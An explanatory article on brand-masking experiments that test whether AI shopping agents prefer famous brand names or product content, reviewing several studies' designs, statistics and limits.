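# Brand masking: testing whether AI shopping agents choose the product or the name

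## What hiding a brand name can show about an AI shopping agent

An AI shopping agent uses a language model to search for products, compare them, and choose or buy one on a person's behalf. A generative search engine is similar, but it searches the web and answers with written text and a few sources or recommendations instead of a page of links. Both reduce a large market to a handful of names. Brand masking is a type of experiment that tests how they choose those names. The experimenter shows a model the same products under their real brand names and again under neutral or invented ones, then compares the choices.

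An ordinary shopping answer doesn't show whether an AI agent chose the product or the name. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reproduces a ChatGPT answer from May 2026 to a request for a good face moisturiser. ChatGPT put CeraVe Moisturizing Cream first, labelled it "Best overall", and gave as reasons that it has no fragrance, dermatologists recommend it, and it works for sensitive skin. The product card showed 4.8 stars from about 186,900 reviews. We would expect this answer if the stars and the formula earned the recommendation, but also if the model would have named CeraVe almost whatever the page contained, because the name was so common in its training text.

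Well-known brands also tend to have more reviews and sometimes have better products, so collecting more answers does little to show whether an agent is choosing the name. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gathered 19,200 answers from three generative search engines and still concluded that such an audit cannot separate a preference for a brand's name from a preference for its content. They therefore added a controlled experiment where they changed the name and kept the pages the same.

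### What the model brings and what the page supplies

Training adjusts a language model's internal weights so that it gives a higher probability to the correct next word in a very large body of text. If reviews, forum threads and advertisements often mention one brand soon after phrases like "best moisturiser for dry skin", the model becomes more likely to produce that name after similar phrases. This leaning exists only in the model's probabilities, not as a score that someone wrote into it. A brand prior is a leaning of this kind, towards or against a brand, that the model has from training before it reads the page. Saying that a model "knows" a brand is shorthand for saying that it learned enough in training to recognise the name and attach facts to it.

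Those facts can include product lines, endorsement history and consumer sentiment, which Chu and Hou list alongside simple recognition of the name. They say their experiments measure the combined effect of all these without separating them. A model that favours a name may therefore be responding to fame, or to praise from thousands of satisfied customers in its training text. Whether the prior is an error or useful evidence is a separate question.

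On-page signals are everything the agent can read about a product when it chooses, including the price, star rating, reviews, specifications and badges. Sellers control much of this. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of seller influence on AI shoppers, cites earlier experiments in which edits to an image steered a model's choice, and others in which a new title alone raised an item's exposure in a recommender. So if the masked page in a brand test also has a different photograph or a smoother sentence, the experimenter may wrongly attribute a change in the model's choice to the name.

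### The three arms of a masking experiment

A brand-masking experiment can compare three conditions, called arms. In the real-name arm, the model sees each product under its real brand name. In the masked arm, the experimenter replaces that name with a neutral or invented one and leaves all other facts unchanged. In the relabelled arm, the experimenter puts another real brand's name on the same product page. Monaco and colleagues used all three. For example, they showed models a page for ASICS running shoes, and also showed them the same page with the brand changed to Nike, Mizuno, or Kervino, a company that does not exist.

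To hide a brand name on a page, testers also have to remove it from product names, the names of proprietary technologies, model codes and the web address. Even then, a model may recognize the brand from a characteristic phrase or an unusual feature. Masking is less effective when this ability, called residual recognition, is strong.

The quantity of interest is the brand effect, the change in choice share or rank when only the name on a product changes. For choices it is

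Brand effect = P(choose product | real name, page) − P(choose product | neutral name, same page)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". If a model picks a product in 60% of trials under its real name and in 45% under a neutral one, the brand effect is 15 percentage points. Where the model ranks products instead of picking one, the brand effect is a number of positions: a page that comes third under its real name and fourth under an invented one has a brand effect of one position.

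The formula leaves out the rival products, whose names also matter. If the experimenter masks one page while its competitors keep famous names, the model may recommend that page less often because it favours the real brand, or because of a separate unknown-name penalty, a general tendency to avoid recommending names it does not recognise. If every page carries an unfamiliar name, the penalty applies equally to all of them and does not affect which one the model chooses. Two studies can therefore both report a "brand effect" but have measured different things, depending on what the other products were called.

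The models' tasks also matter. In their controlled experiment, Monaco and colleagues put five full product pages in the prompt and gave the models no web access. Chu and Hou mostly gave their models short lists of two or ten products. Neither team sent an agent through a working shop, where it would also have to decide what to search for and which pages to open. Both papers are recent preprints.

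### Familiar brands and popular brands

The claim that AI "prefers big brands" can refer to two different effects. The familiarity effect is the advantage of a brand the model knows over one it has never seen, when the content is the same. The popularity effect is the advantage of a more popular brand over a less popular one when the model knows both. In the running-shoe case, comparing the Mizuno page with the otherwise identical Kervino page tests for familiarity, while comparing Nike with Mizuno tests for popularity. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by how often people in Italy search for the brand on Google. They took their less popular brands from names the engines had already given in answer to the same question, so these brands were only relatively obscure.

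A model could easily show one effect without the other. For example, it might show a familiarity effect but no popularity effect if it treated all the names it recognises alike and rated those it doesn't recognise lower. The two effects also hurt different firms. A small maker with twenty years of reviews is at little risk from a familiarity effect but at considerable risk from a popularity effect. A company founded after the model's training ended faces the familiarity effect however good its page is.

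An experiment that sets one famous brand against several invented ones cannot separate these possibilities. The model may choose the famous brand because it favours that brand in particular, or because it avoids unfamiliar names and only one option is familiar. Relabelling the same page with several real brands helps distinguish the two. If they all raise the page's selection rate over an invented name by about the same amount, recognition explains most of the effect. If the amounts differ widely, the model favours particular brands.

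People showed a similar pattern in one small experiment. Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter?*, repeatedly gave fifteen participants the same mixture of colas, announcing each sip as Coca-Cola, Pepsi, a German supermarket's own River Cola, or an invented brand called "T-Cola". Participants liked the drink more under either of the two strong names than under River Cola or T-Cola. Their ratings did not differ significantly between Coca-Cola and Pepsi, or between River Cola and T-Cola, though with only fifteen people the experiment could have missed a modest difference. River Cola was a real brand, but the experimenters doubted that German shoppers could have recalled its logo. A real brand can be unfamiliar to a model too.

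### An invented example with two pages

Suppose a model must choose between two pages for the same sort of product, and one product is better, perhaps with a lower price and a higher rating. The experimenter runs many trials with the brand names in three arrangements. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Names on the two pages | Better page wins | Worse page wins |
|---|---|---|
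| Both masked | 85% | 15% |
| Known name on the better page, neutral name on the worse | 95% | 5% |
| Known name on the worse page, neutral name on the better | 70% | 30% |

The better page loses 25 points (95 − 70) when the known name moves from it to the worse page. Comparison with the masked arm splits this loss into the two brand effects that the formula defines. The name adds 10 points to the better page (95 − 85) and 15 points to the worse one (30 − 15).

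In the same table, the known brand wins 95% of trials with the better page and 30% with the worse one, so the better page raises its win rate by 65 percentage points. This imaginary model has a clear brand prior, but page content affects its choices far more. Sales records from a market where the known brand happens to have the better page would show only the 95%, which is consistent with either merit or bias.

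The 25 points can also be read as the share of choices that the brand decides, if we assume that a known name never counts against the page that carries it. Under that assumption, in 70% of trials the better page would win whichever page had the name, in 5% the worse page would win whichever page had the name, and in the remaining 25% the page with the name would win. Differences between the pages, or chance, decide the other 75% of choices.

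A claim such as "brand matters more for weak products" can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. In percentage points, the name helps the worse page more (15 points against 10), but the better page started at 85% and had only 15 points left to gain. In odds, the name helps the better page more, multiplying its odds of winning by about 3.4 (from 5.7:1 to 19:1), compared with about 2.4 for the worse page. Monaco and colleagues reduced this problem by having the models rank the five real pages first, then manipulating the page whose average rank was closest to the middle, so that it had room to move both up and down.

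### Human forerunners

Consumer researchers ran much the same test on people long before language models existed. Hoyer and Brown (1990) used peanut butter in *Effects of Brand Awareness on Choice for a Common, Repeat-Purchase Product*, and Decision Science News summarises their figures in *Recognition can be stronger than perception*. People who tasted three unlabelled samples picked the better peanut butter 59% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When the better one was in a jar with an unknown label, only 20% chose it, and 73% preferred a worse one with a nationally known label. The name outweighed the content, the reverse of the invented example. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% still chose the known label.

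Correspondence audits apply the idea to hiring. Researchers send employers written applications and change only the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers also varied the quality of the CVs, which let them compare the effect of a name with the effect of experience. A White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. They also found that a better CV helped applicants with White-sounding names more than it helped the others, which they could not have learned by varying only the names.

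### Why the order must rotate and the trials repeat

A model can favour a product only because of its place in the list or on the page. This position effect is large enough to distort a comparison that doesn't control for it. The page that Monaco and colleagues manipulated had an average rank of 3.27 out of 5 when it came first in the prompt and 3.54 when it came last (1 is the best rank). In one of Chu and Hou's experiments, with 14,395 valid trials, list position accounted for 6.5% of the variance in rank. If the known brand always came first in the real-name arm and the masked products came in random order, some of the apparent brand effect would be due to position. Balancing the order prevents this. Monaco and colleagues used ten arrangements of their five pages, in which each page appeared in each position equally often, and used the same ten for every version of the manipulated page.

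Repeating each trial helps separate a brand effect from chance. A language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce CeraVe on one run and a rival on the next. In the invented example, with 20 independent trials in each arm, the standard error of the difference between 95% and 85% is about 9 points, nearly as large as the 10-point effect. With 400 trials in each arm, it falls to about 2 points, small enough to distinguish the effect clearly from chance. Chu and Hou ran 20 to 30 repetitions for each combination of conditions, then pooled the results across models, languages and product types, for totals in the hundreds or thousands.

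However, repeating one prompt more times cannot show that a result holds for other products. Chu and Hou acknowledge that calls to the same model with the same sort of prompt are not fully independent, and they checked their main results by resampling whole blocks of calls that shared a model, product type and language, instead of single calls. Monaco and colleagues went further. Their main design produced 38,400 rankings, but they treated the 24 shopping questions behind them as the sample, so their margins of error reflect how much the effect varies between questions.

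## Store experiments that leave real brand names in place

Chu and Hou, and Monaco and colleagues, put product text directly in the prompt. Two research platforms, ACES and ABxLab, come closer to a shop because the agent looks at product listings and adds a product to a cart. Both platforms change prices and labels under controlled conditions, so they give good evidence about on-page signals. But every product keeps its real brand name, which makes it hard to tell how much of a product's appeal comes from the name.

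### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, describes ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock shop they first presented in August 2025. It displays eight products of one type in two rows of four. The products are real ones from Amazon, by both well-known and niche brands, in eight categories ranging from toothpaste and staplers to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to choose a good product for someone with no particular requirements. It can't scroll, open a product page or read the reviews, so ACES tests the choice itself but not the search before it.

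In each trial, the software shuffles the eight positions and randomly changes every product's price, star rating and number of reviews. It also puts a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a low-stock warning on another. A real shop might give "Overall Pick" to products that already sell well, making it impossible to tell whether the tag or the product attracted the buyer. ACES assigns the tag at random, which separates the tag's effect from the product's.

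### How a conditional logit turns choices into effects

Position, price, rating, reviews and tags all change at once, so the researchers need a way to separate their effects. They use a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice among several options. It gives each listing a score:

score = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × ln(number of reviews) + c × rating + product constant

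The logarithms (ln) make equal percentage changes count equally, so a cut from $40 to $20 has the same effect as a cut from $10 to $5. The product constant captures whatever makes one product more or less attractive than another after the other terms have done their work. The probability of a choice is then

P(choose product) = exp(score of that product) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

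The researchers fit the model by finding the coefficients that make the agent's actual choices most probable. Their main estimates use between 3,756 and 3,953 choices for each AI model.

Adding d to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by exp(d). For Claude Sonnet 4, the rating coefficient is 4.913, so raising a rating by 0.1 stars adds 0.491 to the score and multiplies the odds by about 1.63. If the agent chose a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the higher rating would raise that to 15.4%.

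### Position and badges against price and ratings

The table applies this calculation to a product that starts with a 10% chance of selection. Each row changes only one thing.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
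| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Double the number of reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

All three models respond to price, ratings and reviews in the direction a sensible shopper would. Their sensitivity to price is broadly similar to estimates for people choosing between brands. But an "Overall Pick" tag that the software assigned at random helps a product far more than a 10% discount. The "Sponsored" tag hurts a little, although a seller who buys an advertisement usually gets a better place on the page, which could more than make up for it.

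The best place on the page depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 favours the second and third columns of the top row, where it chooses a product about five times as often as it would in the bottom right corner if its rate there were 4.5%. GPT-4.1 favours the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Most of the effect remained when the team told the agents to ignore position. It also remained when the team replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so it isn't just a problem with reading images.

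Newer models have since replaced all three. *Agentic Commerce World*, a paper on another test environment for shopping agents, dates Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 5 to 30 June 2026. *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's comparison of AI models, already lists Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several versions of Gemini 4. On their poster, Besbes and colleagues also name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which have newer successors too. The team found that agents had improved over time on simple tasks with one clearly best product, but that a product's position still strongly affected their choices.

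The exact numbers in the table may therefore be a poor guide to current agents. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, and the effect of the top row changed from slightly negative to clearly positive.

### Why the product constant is not a brand effect

Brand names are prominent in ACES. In the sample data from Besbes and colleagues, one title begins "Boka Fluoride Free Toothpaste" and another "Colgate Optic White". The agents can read these names. None of the seven models the team tested made a mistake when asked for a Colgate toothpaste or an OtterBox phone cover.

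But the Colgate name always comes with the same photograph, the same title and the same toothpaste. Price and rating vary independently of the name, while these other features never do. Everything that stays with the product ends up in its constant:

product constant = brand prior + picture + wording + features and quality that the model infers

The experiment can estimate only the total effect of a brand's name and the product differences it doesn't control for. Suppose Colgate's constant is 1 point higher than Boka's. With equal prices, ratings, reviews, tags and positions, the agent would choose Colgate about 2.7 times as often as Boka. The name might be the reason, or the agent might rate a whitening toothpaste as a better fit for a typical buyer than Boka's fluoride-free one, in which case it would make the same choice if both had invented names.

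Another ACES experiment shows how much a title's wording can affect an agent's choices. The team picked one product in each category at random and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title without inventing features. The new title for a mousepad from the brand Aothia raised its share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was also the shopper, although the brand, picture, price and rating stayed the same. This gain was unusually large. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, and the average gain ranged from 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 5.6 for GPT-4.1. Still, an analyst who treated the mousepad's constant as the strength of the Aothia brand would have mistaken the effect of the new title for a much stronger brand.

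The change of Gemini version presents a similar problem. A Fitbit Versa watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points when the final version replaced the preview. The page showed the same eight products, so the cause must be the model or chance. The new version may have had a weaker prior for Fitbit, or it may have weighed ratings or pictures differently. Choices in ACES often concentrate on a few products, but this doesn't identify a brand prior either, because those products may have better features.

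In one set of tests, the team removed brand differences by making all eight listings the same product and giving only one a better price or rating. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the listing with a rating 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Brand preference cannot explain these errors. The tests show how well an agent notices a small advantage, but they can't measure how much a brand name affects an agent's choice because every listing had the same name.

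### ABxLab: changing a page before the agent sees it

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which they presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their software, ABxLab, sits between a website and the agent. Each time the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, edits its HTML (the code that contains the text and layout) and passes the edited version on. It can change a price or insert a sentence without changing the website itself.

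ABxLab's method could work on almost any shop, but the experiments used OneStopMarket, an online shop that researchers use to test agents. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the better product to the cart. It sees only text, but it can click, scroll and move between tabs, so ABxLab includes some of the navigation that ACES omits. The agent still doesn't have to find the products.

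The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Besides prices and ratings, they studied nudges, short persuasive messages such as "This product is a best seller!" In each set of trials they used 50 pairs of products and tried every message on each product in turn, as well as no message. Because each product is compared with itself, its brand can't explain the average effect of a nudge.

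They made the pairs more alike in two steps. In the original pairs, ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and prices by at most 50%. They first selected new pairs with identical ratings, then used the software to make the displayed prices in these new pairs identical too.

For GPT-5, being cheaper raised a product's chance of selection by 24.5 percentage points in the original pairs and by 75.5 points when ratings were equal. When prices were also equal, the originally cheaper product no longer had a significant advantage, but the effect of a nudge rose to 53.3 points, from 13.4 in the original pairs. A signal that seems weak when ratings differ can decide the choice when they are equal. If the same applies to brand names, the fully matched pairs would be a good place to look for their effect.

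Cherep and colleagues infer from the fully matched pairs that agents responded to the prices rather than to other features that go with a low price. This inference is reasonable for the average pair, but it doesn't rule out brand effects. A famous name might help the originally cheaper product in one pair and the more expensive product in another, and the two effects would cancel in the average. The matched pages still differ in names, descriptions and features, and the matching rules do not cover the number of reviews.

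ABxLab's results also suggest that the ACES model may overstate the effect of large price cuts, even if it describes small ones well. In ABxLab's trials, a product gained a clear advantage once it was noticeably cheaper, but a larger discount added little. The ACES model assumes that each further percentage cut in price multiplies the odds by the same amount.

### The comparison with human shoppers

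Cherep and colleagues also recruited 30 people to make 50 choices each from the original pairs. A product's chance of being chosen rose by 9.4 percentage points if it was cheaper, 5 points if it had a higher rating and 9.9 points if it had a nudge, but only the effect of nudges was statistically significant. The effects of order, rating, price and nudges averaged about 7 points in size for people, compared with about 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least sensitive model, and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4, the most sensitive.

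In the original pairs, nine of the 17 models had a smaller estimated response to nudges than the human participants did, although Cherep and colleagues conclude on their project page that agents were far more susceptible than humans "across all attributes and conditions". The team tested people only on these original pairs, so there is no human comparison for the matched pairs, where many of the models responded most to nudges.

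People responded less to ratings and prices than the agents did, but that also doesn't show what they based their choices on. They may have relied on brand names more than the agents did, or on product features, or they may have disagreed with one another about what makes a good product.

### What a masked arm would add

In ACES, the experimenter could repeat the trials with invented brand names in all eight titles and re-estimate the product constants. Only the differences between constants matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose Colgate's constant is 1 point above Boka's under the real names and 0.6 points above it under invented ones. The names would account for 0.4 points of the gap, which multiplies Colgate's odds against Boka by about 1.5. The other 0.6 would come from the wording, pictures and features. The experimenter could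 also use the price coefficient to convert the 0.4 points into an equivalent discount.

Renaming all eight products at once would also keep the unknown-name penalty out of the comparison. A relabelled arm could instead rotate the eight real names across the eight products, so that the statistical model could estimate one constant for each name and another for each page. The photographs would need editing too, because packaging often shows the brand, but the text-only version of ACES avoids this problem.

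ABxLab already has the software for such a test. It could take the pairs with equal ratings and prices and swap the two brand names, leaving the rest of each page alone. If the agent still chose the same name after the swap, the name would be responsible. Beyond the page text, the swap would also have to cover the titles of the agent's open tabs, their web addresses and the product's catalogue code, all of which the agent sees in the example that Cherep and colleagues publish.

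In the same example, the experimenter can't swap brand names between the two pages, because one sells "SuperEQ S8" headphones and the other has only a generic description, "Bluetooth Stereo Headset". The experimenter could replace "SuperEQ" with an invented name, but the test would then measure the value of that particular name. Measuring the value of having a brand name would require another version with no brand.

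## One known brand against nine invented ones with the same specifications

ACES and ABxLab kept every product's real brand name in their shops, so they couldn't measure how much a name affects an agent's choice. Chu and Hou gave a model ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, but only one had a real brand name. They then improved the invented products in small steps to find out how much better an unknown product has to look before a model recommends it.

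The prompt gave the models these products as a written list, so the experiments cover only the last step of a shopping agent's work, choosing a product.

### Thirty-six invented brands

The main experiments use four kinds of skincare product. CeraVe is the real brand for moisturisers and cleansers, Paula's Choice for beta hydroxy acid exfoliants, and EltaMD for sunscreens. Chu and Hou chose skincare because buyers can't easily judge it before they use it and competing products often contain nearly the same active ingredients, so a brand's reputation can matter a lot.

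To check that the models knew these brands, the team asked each model to name its top five brands in each category. With English prompts, these brands appeared in every list. With Chinese prompts, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of lists, and CeraVe appeared in between a third and all of them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposed 30 invented brand names for each category. The team dropped any name with more than 100 Google results, then tried the rest on all three test models and dropped those that prompted answers with specific product knowledge. This left nine names per category, including PureGlow Essence, SunGuardia and ExfoTech Systems.

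These checks make it likely that the names were new to the models, but a new name can still have associations. "ExfoTech Systems" may sound more like an equipment supplier than a skincare brand. Each product also had its own short description, which Chu and Hou call neutral, so the products differed in slightly more than their names.

The experiments tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, each in English and Chinese. The buyer was always a 25-year-old male programmer with oily, acne-prone skin, who lived in California in the English prompts and in Shanghai in the Chinese ones. Depending on the experiment, the model recommended one product from the list, chose between two, or ranked all ten.

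### Ten products with identical specifications

In the first experiment, every product had a rating of 4.5 and 5,000 reviews, and all ten products in a category had the same price, volume and active ingredients. A model with no brand preference would recommend the real brand about 10% of the time. Instead, the models recommended it in all 670 valid trials, which covered every model, both languages and all four categories. Chu and Hou divide the actual rate by the rate expected without brand preference to get the Incumbent Advantage Index, which is 10 here.

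With ten products, 10 is also the highest value the index can take, so it can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak but consistent one. If nothing else separates the products, a model that only slightly prefers CeraVe might still choose it every time. The sunscreen results fit this reading, since the models chose EltaMD in every Chinese trial but rarely named it when the team asked in Chinese for their favourite brands.

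The experiment had no masked arm, in which all ten names would be invented. If the team had run one and balanced the order of the products, each would presumably have won about 10% of trials, so the brand effect is roughly 90 percentage points. This may not harm the buyer, because if the ten products really are equal, any of them is a good choice and a known name is a reasonable way to pick one. It harms the other nine sellers, whose products are never chosen.

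### What happens when the invented brand is better

The second experiment paired one real brand with one invented brand and gave each either good or bad specifications. The table shows how often the real brand won in 2,769 valid trials.

| Specifications | Real brand wins |
|---|---|
| Both good | 96.6% |
| Both bad | 96.7% |
| Real brand good, invented brand bad | 95.8% |
| Real brand bad, invented brand good | 3.0% |

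When the invented product was clearly better, the real brand's win rate fell from about 97% to 3%, with a range of 1.7% to 4.6% across categories. Hoyer and Brown's peanut butter tasters, by contrast, mostly stayed with the known label. However, they had to judge quality by taste, while the models could read it from the specifications.

Even the remaining 3% may have little to do with brands. The real brand also lost 4.2% of trials when it had both the famous name and the better specifications, which a preference for either brand or quality can't explain. An error rate of a few per cent seems normal for this task. Chu and Hou checked all 21 answers in which a model chose the worse product from the real brand, and none mentioned a feature from outside the prompt. They acknowledge that a model could still have relied on memorised associations without mentioning them.

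Rival products in a shop, however, often differ much less than good and bad specifications do. In the third experiment, the team gave the invented brand an advantage in one respect at a time, either its rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients. They tested four sizes of advantage, as well as no advantage, in 9,220 valid trials. Their published calculations imply that the smallest advantages were 0.1 stars, a 10% lower price and twice as many reviews.

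With no advantage, the invented brand won between 3.6% and 6.0% of trials. With the smallest advantage, it won 64.3% of trials for a better rating, 66.8% for a lower price, 77.3% for better ingredients and 79.7% for more reviews. Bigger advantages added much less. A higher rating never raised its share above 76.7%.

The three models responded very differently to ratings. When the invented brand was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of trials and Gemini in 83%, but Claude in only 22%. In English, Claude chose it just 11% of the time. At larger rating gaps, Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5%, so it still chose the real brand in most trials. The overall figure of 64% combines two models that usually switched to the invented brand with Claude, which usually didn't.

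Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears the most loyal to known brands, but some of that apparent loyalty could be a weak response to small rating differences. The team didn't test how often it would choose the better-rated product if both names were invented. In ACES, an older version, Claude Sonnet 4, missed a 0.1-star advantage in more than a quarter of trials even when every listing was the same product. Insensitivity to ratings probably doesn't explain all of the newer model's apparent loyalty, since Sonnet 4.6 stayed with the real brand in 78% of trials, but the tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other.

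### The threshold of 0.075 stars

Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needs a rating advantage of only 0.075 stars to win half the time. No trial used that advantage. The invented brand won 6.0% of trials with no advantage and 64.3% with 0.1 stars, and the team drew a straight line between these two results to find where it crosses 50%:

threshold = 0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

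This method, linear interpolation, would give the right answer if the win rate rose steadily between the two tested points. But a model might switch as soon as one rating is higher than the other, in which case 0.01 stars would work as well as 0.1, or it might ignore any gap below 0.1. The data fit all three possibilities equally well. The distinction has little practical use where a shop displays ratings to one decimal place, because an agent would see 4.5 or 4.6 and never 4.575.

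The team obtained their other thresholds, a 7.3% discount and 1.6 times as many reviews, in the same way. All the thresholds also average over the models. On ratings, Claude never reached 50%, so it has no threshold within the tested range. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini would cross 50% at a somewhat smaller rating advantage than the average suggests. The trials directly support a simpler finding, that a 0.1-star advantage was usually enough for two of the three models.

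### Cables and batteries

Brand names may matter so much in skincare only because buyers find its quality hard to judge. To test this, Chu and Hou repeated the first and third experiments with USB-C cables and AA batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare. The real brands were Anker for cables and Duracell for batteries. Each competed with nine invented names that the models didn't recognise, such as VoltBraid and BrightVolt.

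When one known brand, Anker or Duracell, competed against nine invented brands with identical specifications, the known brand won all 213 valid trials. Another 27 calls, mostly to Gemini in Chinese, gave no usable answer. The table shows how often the invented brand won when only two products competed and the invented one had an advantage in one respect.

| Product and advantage | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Larger advantages |
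|---|---|---|---|
| Skincare, rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75–77% |
| Cables, rating | 0.8% | 43.4% | 66–74% |
| Batteries, rating | 0.8% | 67.3% | 82–87% |
| Skincare, price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 79–82% |
| Cables, price | 1.7% | 46.8% | 79–82% |
| Batteries, price | 0.8% | 83.9% | 92–100% |
| Skincare, reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 87–90% |
| Cables, reviews | 0.8% | 75.7% | 88–96% |
| Batteries, reviews | 0.0% | 78.2% | 96–100% |

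As in skincare, the real brand nearly always wins when the products are equal, and loses much of its advantage as soon as they aren't. So the result isn't limited to products that are hard to assess.

Anker still won more than half of the trials against a cable rated 0.1 stars higher, and also against one with the smallest price advantage. Chu and Hou therefore go too far when they say the brand advantage disappears with any noticeable quality signal. The interpolated rating threshold is 0.13 stars for cables and 0.07 for batteries.

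### Why brand "explains" only 1.2% of the variance

In the fourth experiment, the models ranked all ten products. The team varied whether each product had a real or an invented name, the quality of its specifications (high, medium or low), and its position in the list. Quality accounted for 82.4% of the variance in rank, and brand for 1.2%.

The 1.2% is the brand's share of the variance in ranks, meaning how widely the ranks spread around their average. A factor's share depends both on how strongly the model responds to it and on how much the experimenters vary it. The experimenters could have made the brand's share larger or smaller by choosing different quality levels, without any change in the models, so the 1.2% alone doesn't show how strongly the models respond to brands.

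Suppose half the products have a real name and half an invented one, and the real name improves a product's rank by one position. A factor that splits the trials equally and moves the average rank by d positions contributes (d/2)² to the variance, so the name contributes 0.25. If half the products are excellent and half are terrible, and this difference moves them by eight positions, quality contributes 16. The brand's share of the combined variance is then 0.25/16.25, or about 1.5%. If the experimenter narrows the quality gap until it moves products by only two positions, quality contributes 1 and the brand's share rises to 20%, although the name still improves rank by one position.

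The products in the real experiment varied very widely in quality. High-quality products ranked first on average whatever their name, and low-quality ones ranked last or nearly last. If an agent had already filtered a shop's results by rating and price, the remaining products would differ much less, and brand would probably explain a larger share of the variance.

The average also combines quality levels at which the brand had different effects. A high-quality product already came first, so the name couldn't raise its rank. The name barely helped a low-quality product, which had an average rank of 9.61 out of 10 with the real brand. At medium quality, however, products with the real name had an average rank of 1.50, compared with 5.62 for those with an invented name, which is close to the 5.5 expected from a random order. The trials used every list position, so position doesn't explain the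 difference.

Chu and Hou therefore describe brand as a tie-breaker that matters most when the model has no other basis for choosing. This fits ABxLab, where short persuasive messages also had their largest effects once ratings and prices were equal. The description fits GPT-4o-mini and Gemini better than Claude, which usually chose the real brand even when the invented one had a higher rating.

A tie-breaker can still decide a large share of sales if ties are common. They may be common in skincare, where products have similar ingredients. The experiments measure what models do in a tie, but not how often a shopping agent would face one.

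### A preference for the known brand or a reluctance to name unknown ones

Every list in these experiments contained exactly one real brand, so a penalty for unknown names would explain the 670 wins out of 670 just as well as a preference for the real brands would.

Chu and Hou acknowledge that those trials alone can't settle the question, but they offer two arguments against a penalty for unknown names. If models penalized unknown names, an invented brand should need a large advantage to be chosen, but a small one was usually enough. And if the penalty were the same for every unknown name, every real brand should be equally hard to beat, but Anker was harder to beat than Duracell.

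The argument from small advantages does rule out an absolute refusal to recommend unknown names. It doesn't rule out a mild reluctance. Suppose a known name adds *b* points to a product's score and an unknown name subtracts *u* points. In every trial one product has the known name and its rivals have unknown ones, so the gap between them is always

brand gap = b + u

A low threshold means that *b* + *u* is small relative to what a better rating or price adds. It doesn't show how much of the sum comes from each term, because a model with *b* = 0.5 and *u* = 0 would make the same choices as one with *b* = 0 and *u* = 0.5.

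The comparison between Anker and Duracell is more informative, because an identical penalty for all unknown names can't by itself explain a difference between two real brands. But the products differ too, and the models may give a 0.1-star advantage less weight for cables than for batteries, or find the invented battery names more convincing. Also, if Anker's name were much stronger, it should be harder to beat on every measure, yet the smallest advantage in reviews gave almost the same result for both products, 75.7% and 78.2%. Even if Anker does have the stronger name, this shows only that *b* varies between brands, and the penalty *u* could still exist.

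A better test would include several real brands, some better known than others, in the same list as the invented ones. For cleansers, Chu and Hou could have added La Roche-Posay, which appeared in 80% of the models' top-five lists, compared with 93% for CeraVe. If CeraVe still won nearly every trial, avoiding unknown names couldn't be the reason, but recognition would be the better explanation if the two brands shared the wins. An obscure real brand would also show whether the models avoid only invented-sounding names or all unfamiliar ones.

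Changing a single name among real competitors doesn't show which explanation is right either. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which uses AI agents to simulate the users of a recommender system, changed "Neutrogena" to the invented "Neutrovia" and kept everything else the same. After ten rounds, the product had 332 likes under the invented name, compared with 468 under the real one. Either explanation could account for this 29% drop.

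Monaco and colleagues provide more useful evidence because they tested the same page under both more and less popular real brands. The page ranked 0.19 positions higher under a less popular real brand than under an invented one. Switching to a more popular brand added only another 0.05 positions, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from having a name the model recognises, and less from how famous that name is. The skincare trials used different models and products, so the same may not be true there, but the result makes the unknown-name objection harder to dismiss than Chu and Hou suggest.

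### Authority claims and their value in stars

If a small difference can break a tie, a seller might be able to create that difference just by writing a more impressive description. Chu and Hou tested this with pairs of products with identical specifications. The real brand kept a neutral description, while the invented brand's description included one of five kinds of marketing claim.

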